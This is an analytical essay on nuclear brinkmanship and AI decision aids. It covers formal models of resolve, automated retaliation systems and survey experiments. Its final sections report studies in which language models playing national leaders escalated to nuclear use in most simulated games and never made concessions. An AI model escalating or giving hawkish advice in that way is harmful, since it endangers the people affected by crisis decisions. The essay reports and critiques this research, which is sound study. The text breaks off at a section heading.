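Schelling compared the two sides in brinkmanship to climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where the ground is loose and both might fall. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba was an example of brinkmanship, as Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain in *We haven't got but one more day*. The blockade was unlikely to start a war at once, but Kennedy could not fully control what followed. The Navy mostly kept to its standard procedures, although McNamara had told it to take a softer approach. On 27 October, a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. The same day, the crew of a Soviet submarine considered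 firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know they had. For the threat to work, the danger had to be high enough to make Khrushchev give way and low enough for Kennedy to tolerate.

### Measuring resolve

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turns this contest into a formal model. A state's resolve, r, is the highest risk of nuclear disaster it will run in order to prevail. Suppose winning is worth 1, yielding is worth 0 and disaster is worth −D. A state that could be sure of winning by running a risk of r would expect

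(1 − r) − rD

It accepts the risk as long as this is at least 0, which is what it would get by yielding. Its resolve is therefore

r = 1 / (1 + D)

If disaster is 19 times as bad as winning is good, D is 19 and the state's resolve is 5 percent. If D is 9, its resolve is 10 percent.

Yielding may also be humiliating. If it is worth −1 instead of 0, the formula becomes 2/(1 + D), and a state with D at 19 will accept a 10 percent risk instead of 5 percent. An aid would therefore have to estimate both how much the opponent's leaders want to win and how badly they would take a defeat.

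In Powell's model, a crisis grows more dangerous the longer it lasts, and each state decides when to quit. If both states know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one knows it cannot win, so it gives way before a crisis starts rather than run a risk for nothing. This happens even if neither knows the other's exact resolve. Crises arise only when the states are uncertain which of them is more resolute, because each can then hope the other will quit first.

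Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which states bid with risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk until the lower bidder quits. In his main example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. Holding on longer would improve its chance of winning without making victory certain, so the extra danger isn't worth it.

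### How an estimate can prevent or cause a crisis

Powell's model does not include AI aids, so this extension and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose A's resolve is 5 percent and B's is 10 percent. If both sides know this, A leaves B alone. But if A's aid wrongly estimates B's resolve at 3 percent, A makes a demand and expects B to give way at once. B refuses because it knows it is more resolute. If A trusts its aid, it may take the refusal for a bluff and hold on until the risk passes 3 percent and B's continued refusal disproves the estimate.

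An aid can do similar damage even if it reports a range of possibilities. Suppose an aid leads the state with 10 percent resolve in Powell's main example to lower the midpoint of its estimate of the rival's resolve from 10 percent to about 2.7 percent. Suppose also that the state thinks its rival knows about this low estimate, but the rival behaves as before. Powell's equations then imply that the state would let the risk climb to almost 10 percent before quitting. On average, it would run a risk of about 4.4 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

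Accurate estimates can also be dangerous. Powell finds that the risk is low when a rival is very likely to be weak, rises as the rival looks tougher, and falls again when the rival is very likely to be the stronger side. If an aid correctly indicates that a supposedly weak rival may be quite determined, it could move two states from a clear balance of resolve to an uncertain one.

In an earlier model, from *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, Powell found that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails. An aid could therefore correctly identify the more resolute side and still mispredict which side will back down.

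### When safer control leads to more challenges

A one-step model shows how such estimates interact with the accident risk, k, which is the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war although neither side chose it. State A decides whether to challenge state B. Any challenge carries the risk k. If there is no accident, B yields with probability q and A gets 1. If B doesn't yield, A backs down and gets 0. A challenges when

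(1 − k)q − kD > 0

which means that q must exceed kD/(1 − k). With D at 19, A needs a q above 0.19 if k is 1 percent, but above 0.79 if k is 4 percent.

Suppose A faces many disputes, and q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. The table gives the average risk of war per dispute, including disputes in which A does nothing. In the fourth column, A's aid overstates q by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. In the last column, the aid always correctly predicts whether B will yield.

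| Accident risk (k) | Share of disputes in which A challenges | Risk of war if A knows q | Risk if A's aid overstates q | Risk if A knows what B will do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 81% | 0.81% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 3% | 41% | 1.24% | 1.84% | 1.50% |
| 4% | 21% | 0.83% | 1.63% | 2.00% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second column shows the share of challenges when A knows q. At an accident risk of 5 percent, which equals A's resolve, A never challenges. Making nuclear forces less prone to accidents can therefore raise the overall risk of war, which is another case of the stability–instability paradox. If better control cuts the accident risk k from 4 to 3 percent, A challenges twice as often and the risk of war rises by half. Even a cut from 4 to 1 percent barely lowers the risk of war.

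An overconfident aid almost doubles the risk at k = 4 percent, from 0.83 to 1.63 percent. It does less harm at k = 1 percent, where A would challenge most opponents anyway. An aid that understated q by 0.2 would cut the risk at k = 4 percent to 0.03 percent, but A would give up many disputes that it would probably have won.

The perfect forecast lowers the risk when k is 1 percent and raises it when k is 3 or 4 percent. Without the forecast, a high accident risk deters A from challenging even opponents who would probably yield. With it, A challenges every opponent who will yield, and an accident can happen before B yields.

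This result depends on when the danger begins. If an accident can happen only after B refuses, a perfect forecast removes the risk, because A never challenges an opponent who would refuse. Overconfidence still raises the risk, from 0.65 to 1.18 percent at k = 4 percent. This second version probably fits a private diplomatic demand better, while a blockade or a mobilisation is dangerous as soon as it starts. The danger would also disappear if B knew about A's forecast and settled before A made a move.

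In both versions, A accepts the whole accident risk at once. In a model by Barry Nalebuff, which Powell summarises, the risk grows gradually and either side can stop at any time. If crises become dangerous more quickly, states quit sooner and run the same total risk. Safer control would then make no difference. But this result depends on leaders seeing the risk grow, and during the Cuban missile crisis they may not have.

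### What each side missed in Cuba

Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken that lasts 13 days. Each day, either side can concede. If neither does, there is a chance of disaster, which rises from day to day. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and disaster is worth between 0 and −10. Each side knows its own payoff from disaster but not the other's. They guess that the daily chance of disaster started at 1 percent, passed through Kennedy's estimate of 20 percent and rose steeply in the last days. With these inputs, the chance that such a crisis ends in disaster is nearly 60 percent.

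The 60 percent figure depends partly on how bold the players are. By Powell's formula, even the most cautious leader in this model would accept an 18 percent risk of disaster to win. But Dixit and colleagues got similar results when they raised the maximum loss from disaster to 20, which lowers the minimum resolve to about 10 percent. The daily risks are also guesses, so the figure is only a rough indication of the danger.

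During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leadership had decided not to let the crisis lead to war by 22 October, before Kennedy announced the blockade on television. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Washington did not know about either decision. An AI aid that had detected the change in the Soviet position might have helped Kennedy offer a deal sooner. It might also have strengthened the military chiefs' case for a large air strike by suggesting that the Soviet Union would not fight back.

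Khrushchev apparently took a harder line on 26 October because the US Navy was enforcing the blockade gently and the columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed trading American missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. He was partly right to expect a compromise, since Kennedy privately offered the next day to remove the missiles from Turkey. But the United States was also planning an air strike for early the following week. An aid trained to find signs of compromise could have correctly identified the possible deal but missed how little time was left to make it.

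During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a conciliatory private letter and then a tougher public one. Kennedy's advisers thought that the first expressed Khrushchev's own views and that hard-liners had forced him to write the second, or had even taken over. In fact, the Soviet leadership had discussed and approved both. Software that compared the two texts might well have detected the change in tone and produced the same wrong explanation.

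Ellsberg, who worked on the crisis as a junior adviser, put the chance of war at between one in 1,000 and one in 100. He and his immediate superiors reasoned that the United States had so many more nuclear weapons that Khrushchev would have to back down. Ellsberg later accepted the much higher estimates of more senior officials, because he had not known at the time how far the leaders were losing control. An aid could make the same mistake if it had good data on weapons and interests but little on what local commanders were doing. With D at 19 and q at 0.9, a challenge is worth 0.70 if the accident risk is 1 percent, but −1.09 if the risk is really 10 percent.

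### Force, time and emotion

In the one-step model, A can challenge in only one way. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell lets the challenger decide how much force to use. More force improves its chance of winning a limited conflict but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. When extra force adds a lot of risk, highly violent conflict becomes less likely and low-level conflict more likely.

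Safer control can therefore change the size of conflicts as well as their number. Suppose a small operation makes B yield 30 percent of the time and carries a 1 percent risk of an accident, while a large one makes B yield 65 percent of the time and carries a 4 percent risk. With D at 19, the small operation is worth about 0.11 to A and the large one −0.14, so A chooses the small one. If AI halves both accident risks, the small operation is worth 0.20 and the large one 0.26. A then switches to the large operation, and the accident risk doubles from 1 to 2 percent.

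AI planning tools might have a different effect if they helped a state find ways to win something valuable with little force. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that coercing a nuclear rival depends partly on having a limited conventional option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. Such an option makes a given challenge less dangerous, but it could tempt a state into challenges it would otherwise have avoided.

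A state also behaves as if it were more resolute when it expects to suffer less in a disaster. Powell's 2003 paper applies this to missile defence. A system that stopped half the damage would cut D from 19 to 9.5 and raise resolve from 5 to 9.5 percent. If a small nuclear power is clearly more resolute than the United States at first, an American missile defence makes the balance of resolve less clear and raises the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. In Powell's example, the defence has to be almost flawless before that chance falls below its original level. AI that improved interceptors, or found more of the rival's missiles before launch, could have the same effect even if leaders judged the AI's performance correctly.

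The one-step model also assumes that B's chance of yielding does not depend on the accident risk. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, shows why this may be wrong. In his model, a defender decides how strongly to arm, a challenger decides whether to act, and the defender then gives way or fights. Nuclear danger makes fighting worse for both. This discourages the challenger, but it can also make the defender less willing to resist, which the challenger may exploit.

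Safer control could therefore make B more willing to stand firm, which would lower q. Suppose that cutting k from 4 to 3 percent also lowers q by 0.2 in every dispute, but never below zero, and that A knows this. The risk of war then falls from 0.83 to 0.64 percent instead of rising to 1.24 percent. Whether safer control encourages challenges depends on whether A or B responds to it more.

In Schram's model, the danger also depends on how long a conflict lasts. If n is the rate at which nuclear accidents occur, p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war and α sets how quickly such wars end, the chance of a nuclear exchange is

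n / [n + α/(p(1 − p))]

Evenly matched sides fight longest, so they face the greatest danger. With n at 0.2 and α at 1, the chance is 4.8 percent when p is 0.5 and 1.8 percent when p is 0.9. States may therefore try to win quickly. Schram's example is the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956. By this reasoning, military AI would reduce the nuclear danger if it gave one side a decisive advantage, and increase it if it helped a weaker side catch up.

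Schram leaves open whether faster decisions or larger opening attacks might themselves make escalation more likely. If AI doubled both the speed at which conventional wars end and the rate of nuclear accidents, the two effects would cancel out. He also expects a higher accident rate when launch decisions are more automated.

Psychology raises doubts about whether an aid could measure resolve at all. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) object that theorists treat escalation after an accident as automatic, even though a leader still has to choose how to respond. Khrushchev, for instance, merely protested when a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban crisis. Pauly and McDermott argue that chance enters a crisis through accidents, leaders' limited control over their own emotions, and their limited control over other people.

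If they are right, k depends partly on how leaders react, and an AI aid could change it. A report that a local commander had probably acted without orders might calm an angry president, while a report that the same incident was a deliberate provocation might have the opposite effect. Resolve would also be unstable. A leader who planned to yield might refuse the next day after a public humiliation, and an aid that relied on the leader's past behaviour could miss the change. Any estimate of resolve should therefore become less certain after a shock, even if the aid had been accurate until then.

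### Hidden resolve and hidden algorithms

No published model of crisis bargaining appears to include an AI advisor. The closest discussion, *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, starts from the finding that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with many casualties. Satellites make it harder to hide military strength or prepare a surprise attack, so better prediction might also keep the peace. But the article is sceptical, because states that want better deals have a reason to defeat their rivals' predictions. Satellites are also a weak analogy for estimates of resolve, because they can observe military forces but not a leader's willingness to run risks.

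If a government knew that a rival was using AI to estimate its resolve, it could mislead the AI with defiant speeches or staged troop movements. Renic, writing about AI in decisions to go to war, argues that hopes of calculating the probability of escalation are largely misplaced because AI cannot remove the limits on foresight in war. Language models may be particularly prone to overlook concessions, since those in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) never made one in 21 simulated nuclear crises.

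AI also creates a new source of uncertainty between states. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can reveal a rival's weapons and the size of its data centres, but not which algorithms it runs. He expects this to make settlements harder to reach and war more likely, although spies in the rival's leading AI project could reduce the uncertainty.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, tested the effects of such uncertainty in 2023. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a fictional state, Green, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple, over one of Green's allies. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups, only one of which knew how Purple's AI capabilities compared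 with Green's. Everything else was the same, and Purple's scripted moves escalated in each of three rounds.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of options they chose or in how escalatory these were on average. However, the group that lacked information about Purple's AI made 60 percent of its choices from the middle of the escalation scale, compared with 36 percent for the informed group. CSIS interprets these mid-scale moves as probes of Purple's capabilities and resolve. The informed group chose the mildest options more than twice as often, because its players thought Purple's AI would notice weak signals.

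Purple then attacked the ally in the second round. In the third, it launched conventional strikes across the region, hitting Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. The groups still did not differ significantly in how much nuclear risk they saw in their own responses. But in the third round, the group that did not know about Purple's AI chose significantly stronger conventional responses. Its players argued that hitting harder would make up for what they did not know and discourage further fighting.

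CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", which goes further than its evidence. With only 29 players, the exercises could easily have missed a large difference. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so we cannot tell from the study what would have happened if the rival had none. The one clear difference could also be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons, and if these were independent and used the usual 5 percent threshold, there was about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant by luck. CSIS itself calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and for games with different levels of AI capability. The difference in the third round also appeared only after the players agreed that Green and Purple were at war, so it is better evidence about how a war might escalate than about how a crisis might lead to war.

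## Whether AI makes nuclear threats more credible

A government may threaten to use nuclear weapons to protect an ally or to hold on to territory it has seized. If its opponent can retaliate, the opponent has good reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. A leader whose threat is defied would do better to back down. The French president Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) examines whether letting a computer carry out the threat could remove such doubts. An AI aid that only advises might also reduce them, but by less.

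### Tying one's hands

Schelling explained the logic with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can now accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains because the bet makes it too expensive for him to pay more.

The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot get out of it. It can also fail if both sides commit themselves. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each of whom signs a binding offer before the other's arrives. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale, even though both wanted one.

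Delegating a decision can make a threat more credible, as a bet can. A driver might settle a claim to avoid going to court, but an insurance company will sue because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Similarly, a government could give control of nuclear retaliation to whoever is most determined to carry it out. The extreme case is a doomsday machine, which retaliates automatically and which nobody can stop.

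### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union came closest to building a doomsday machine. A KPBS radio interview (2009) introduced its Perimeter system as "a doomsday machine of sorts", but *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a larger role for human officers than that phrase suggests. Perimeter used special missiles that could send launch orders directly to individual silos if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command.

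If Soviet leaders suspected an attack, they could issue a preliminary command that switched on the channels for sending a launch order. The command also allowed a reserve command post to give that order, but only after the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

It is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. Podvig writes that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on during a dangerous period and announced to the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Someone would still have had to assess the situation before launching.

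Perimeter therefore addressed a different doubt from de Gaulle's. Few people questioned whether Soviet leaders would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but an attack that killed them might have prevented retaliation. In a Wired article excerpted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, the journalist Nicholas Thompson cited two sources who said that guaranteed retaliation was also meant to stop overeager Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis.

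Perimeter's history offers little evidence that automation makes threats more persuasive. The Soviet Union did not try to explain its command procedures to the United States and never used the system to demand a concession.

### Experiments with automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested such a demand in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. This first threat is ambiguous because he doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

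Participants then read an explicit threat that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had crossed this line. In one version, Putin's forces had the order but humans kept control. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangements.

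Each member of the public read one of the two explicit versions, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher; 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% |
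| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Higher, but not significantly |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher; support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |

Participants in the first experiment read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later two experiments because a real system might let a human intervene. The effect on the public's willingness to yield was then no longer statistically significant, but the MPs, who read the same milder wording, did become more willing to yield.

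Oddly, the MPs yielded more to the automated threat even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Even in the first experiment, greater belief in the threat explained only a little over a quarter of the automated threat's effect on willingness to yield.

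The effect on the MPs was also small. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs, and the average answer moved by only 0.18 on a seven-point scale. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes "meaningful but modest".

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if the line were crossed rose from 35 percent under the ambiguous threat to 56 percent under an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also made the MPs believe more strongly that nuclear weapons would be used and made them more willing to yield.

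Survey answers may be a poor guide to what leaders would do. The formula for resolve in the previous section implies that someone who would accept a 39 percent risk of disaster thinks disaster is only about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Yet many MPs supported crossing the line. They may have believed the risk was lower than average, or not thought of one nuclear explosion as the start of a full nuclear war. They may also have answered without the fear that a real threat would cause.

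Explicit threats also produced a backlash. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly increase this backlash in the first experiment, perhaps because opinions were already close to one end of the scale. Automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of accidental nuclear use by more than 13 percentage points but had no significant effect on the MPs' estimate.

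Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the target would need time to rearm, while the coercing state could benefit at once. A leader who is losing a war might therefore ignore the backlash.

### From a launch system to an advisor

None of these experiments tested an AI aid that only advises. Shanahan sees growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in nuclear launches, so governments are more likely to adopt an advisory aid than a system that makes the decision itself. But a leader can overrule an aid or switch it off.

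A partial commitment could still deter an opponent. A hawkish advisor, one inclined to recommend escalation, would deter an opponent whose resolve is 5 percent if the opponent believed the advisor's user was more than 5 percent likely to follow its advice. The user might follow it because of automation bias or lack of time.

Politics could add to the pressure to follow an AI's advice. Schelling described union officials who convince their members that an employer can afford a large pay rise, and so risk losing their jobs if they settle for less. A president who has praised the country's AI as wiser than any general might face a similar political risk in ignoring its advice, especially if that advice leaked.

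However, a leader who deliberately chose a hawkish advisor knows that its advice is biased and has good reason to discount it, and the opponent can work this out too. The advisor is a stronger commitment if someone else will have to use it, such as a deputy who takes over in a crisis and does not know how the government adjusted it. But the deputy may also trust its bad advice when no threat is at stake.

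The opponent also has to know about the advisor. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even an automated launch system would be extremely difficult to verify, since no state would willingly share source code that might reveal a weakness. If automation gives states leverage, they have a reason to falsely claim they have automated. With an advisor, even the code would not show how much the leader listens to it. A government could also demonstrate a hawkish setting and change it afterward.

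Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an advisor is actually hawkish and, if it is, a 20 percent chance that the leader would follow its advice. The threat then carries a 6 percent risk. That is barely enough to deter an opponent whose resolve is 5 percent, and not enough to deter one whose resolve is 10 percent.

Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim of automated launch would be easier to believe if intercepted messages supported it or a leader publicly staked their reputation on it. They also think it would be more believable from a government desperate because it is losing a war, or from an autocrat who distrusts their own armed forces. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. These conditions make automated launch more plausible, but an opponent can infer much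 less from them about whether a leader will listen to an advisor.

An AI advisor known to be hawkish might frighten an opponent without making it yield. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) argues that Russia and Western states understand deterrence differently, with Russia relying more on coercive signals, ambiguity and early escalation. AI systems built around these different ideas could misread each other's signals. Advice that one government considers a firm defence might look to its rival like preparation for an attack.

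### When both sides choose a hawkish advisor

There appears to be no published model of this choice, so the following game is an illustration. A and B are in a dispute that they would normally settle by a compromise worth 0.5 to each. Either can first adopt an advisor that always recommends standing firm, and the other can see that it has done so. A leader with such an advisor follows its advice with probability g and otherwise accepts the compromise.

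The two leaders decide independently whether to stand firm or yield. If only one stands firm, that side gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both stand firm, the result is nuclear war, worth −D to each, where D is 19, as in the earlier examples.

| How often leaders follow the advice (g) | Only A has the advisor: A's value, B's value | Both have it: value to each | Chance of war if both have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
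| 2% | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.492 | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.305 | 1% |
| 100% | 1, 0 | −19 | 100% |

It always pays to be the only side with a hawkish advisor. Whether the other side should copy it depends on g. B's advisor makes a difference only when B follows it. If A is not standing firm, B then gains 0.5 by winning instead of compromising. If A is standing firm, B loses D by going to war instead of yielding. B should therefore copy A if

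0.5(1 − g) > gD

With D at 19, g must therefore be below about 2.6 percent. If g is 2 percent, both sides adopt the advisor and end up slightly worse off than if neither had, which is another prisoner's dilemma. If g is 10 percent, B does better without an advisor once A has one. Each side then wants to adopt first, and the danger is that both adopt hawkish advisors before either knows what the other has done.

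In the last row, both sides have a doomsday machine. Such a machine guarantees victory if only one side has it, but disaster if both do. AI advisors are safer because leaders can ignore them, but this also makes them less useful for coercion.

The game favours the first side to commit because B always sees the advisor and always yields when A stands firm. If B doesn't notice the advisor, or refuses on principle to yield to a machine, A may start a nuclear war while trying to win a slightly better settlement.

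### The case for an American system

Two US deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed an automated system in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* because they feared that new Russian and Chinese weapons would leave a president too little time to respond to an attack. These weapons included stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Some might arrive within six minutes of launch. An enemy that expected to destroy the US command system before the president could respond might not fear retaliation.

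Under the proposal, the president would approve responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, choose one of those responses and direct the forces to carry it out. This would go further than Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons instead of waiting for explosions and the loss of the leadership.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces more likely to survive an attack, such as missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept many American deaths before responding. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. They admitted that AI was "no panacea", and that a system could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as a program learns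 from repeated games of Go.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons had not changed the strategic balance. Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so it would give leaders more warning. Its Poseidon nuclear torpedo could not reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but the United States has faced that danger for decades, and some of its own missile submarines are always at sea.

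O'Brien also objected that an adversary could feed false information to US sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. In Go, by contrast, both players can always see every piece on the board. AI has improved a great deal since 2019, which weakens O'Brien's doubts about what it could do with good data, but even a very capable system cannot get data from a destroyed sensor.

O'Brien wanted to use AI as a decision aid instead. Before the Cuban missile crisis, US intelligence photographed the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, months after US commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that linked the photographs in time could have warned the commanders that their invasion force might face nuclear weapons.

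O'Brien preferred to protect the chain of command with mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight. Submarine commanders could also carry sealed instructions for use if the government was destroyed. These measures would make retaliation more certain without letting software start it.

Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of four options. He also objected that they expected AI to be perfect, even though humans make mistakes under stress. In his view, layers of protection have prevented nuclear disasters, and an AI system would need them too. His point about human error is fair, but the need for layers is also a reason to keep a human decision as one of them.

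Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in March 2024 in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. The United States still has no automatic trigger, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. During the Cold War it had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but someone had to decide to use them.

### When the threat rests on a mistake

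An automatic threat may be carried out even against an opponent who has complied with it. In the Estonian scenario, a sensor that mistook a civilian aircraft for a NATO bomber could start a nuclear war. RAND lists a false indication of attack from Russia's "Dead Hand" as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear conflict.

The risk of a false alarm depends heavily on the trigger. Few ordinary events could resemble the conditions that Perimeter's reserve post had to confirm. A system meant to keep NATO aircraft out of Estonia would have to react to much weaker evidence, in airspace full of other aircraft. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. A threat tied to aircraft movements could hardly meet that standard.

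To illustrate the trade-off, suppose A wants to stop B from crossing a line. Success is worth 1 to A, giving way is worth 0 and nuclear war is worth −19. Without a commitment, B crosses the line 30 percent of the time and A gives way. A hawkish advisor that A follows one time in ten reduces the crossing rate to 5 percent, and an automatic system reduces it to 1 percent. When B respects the line, A's system has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a crossing.

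| | B crosses the line | Chance of nuclear war | Value to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No commitment | 30% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Hawkish advisor | 5% | 0.6% | 0.84 |
| Automatic system | 1% | 2.0% | 0.60 |

The automatic system deters B best but leaves A worse off than having no commitment. About half of its risk of war comes from false reports. If these occurred only 0.1 percent of the time, its value would rise to 0.78, but the advisor would still do better, at 0.85.

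The advisor's advantage depends heavily on how bad nuclear war is compared with giving way. In the table, war is 20 times as bad for A. If it were more than about 43 times as bad, A would do better with no commitment, even though B would then cross the line six times as often. In most disputes, war is probably far more than 43 times as bad as giving way. A government might still make the commitment if its own survival were at stake, but its threat to retaliate would then be fairly believable without a hawkish advisor.

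## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Government staff could unintentionally get hawkish advice if the language model they consult favours escalation. Researchers have tested for this tendency in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

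In one of two larger studies from 2026, models led countries through long crises. In the other, they answered hundreds of thousands of separate requests for advice.

### A tournament between three models

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

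On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action that did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 verbal descriptions of actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000 but did not show the scores to the models. A limited strike with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon scored 450.

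The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even just a signal, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

### How often the models went nuclear

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent, and the level of threats against cities in 16. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but the figure is a share of games, not of decisions. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose actions at this level more than 11 percent of the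 time.

The reported share of games with nuclear use may also be slightly too high. Payne counts every action scored at 450 or more as tactical use, but two of the actions above that level are only threats. He mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the models may have used nuclear weapons in as few as 17 games.

The table gives each model's results. The first three rows are shares of the 14 times the model led a country, counting both sides when it played itself. The win rates exclude games a model played against itself.

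| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached tactical use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but Gemini was the only model to choose it, and did so once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. The forum post objects that the paper still describes GPT-5.2 as willing to wage all-out nuclear war. It also notes that the 46 accidents could only make moves more aggressive. The paper's totals therefore include some moves that no model chose.

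The models never made a concession, although eight of the 30 options involved one. Their mildest action in the tournament was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Nuclear use rarely made the opponent retreat. After nuclear use at the tactical level or above, opponents de-escalated 18 percent of the time according to the paper's main text and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) according to its appendix. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, gives 25 percent for tactical nuclear use, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear actions, including signals.

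### Forecasts that failed at the deadline

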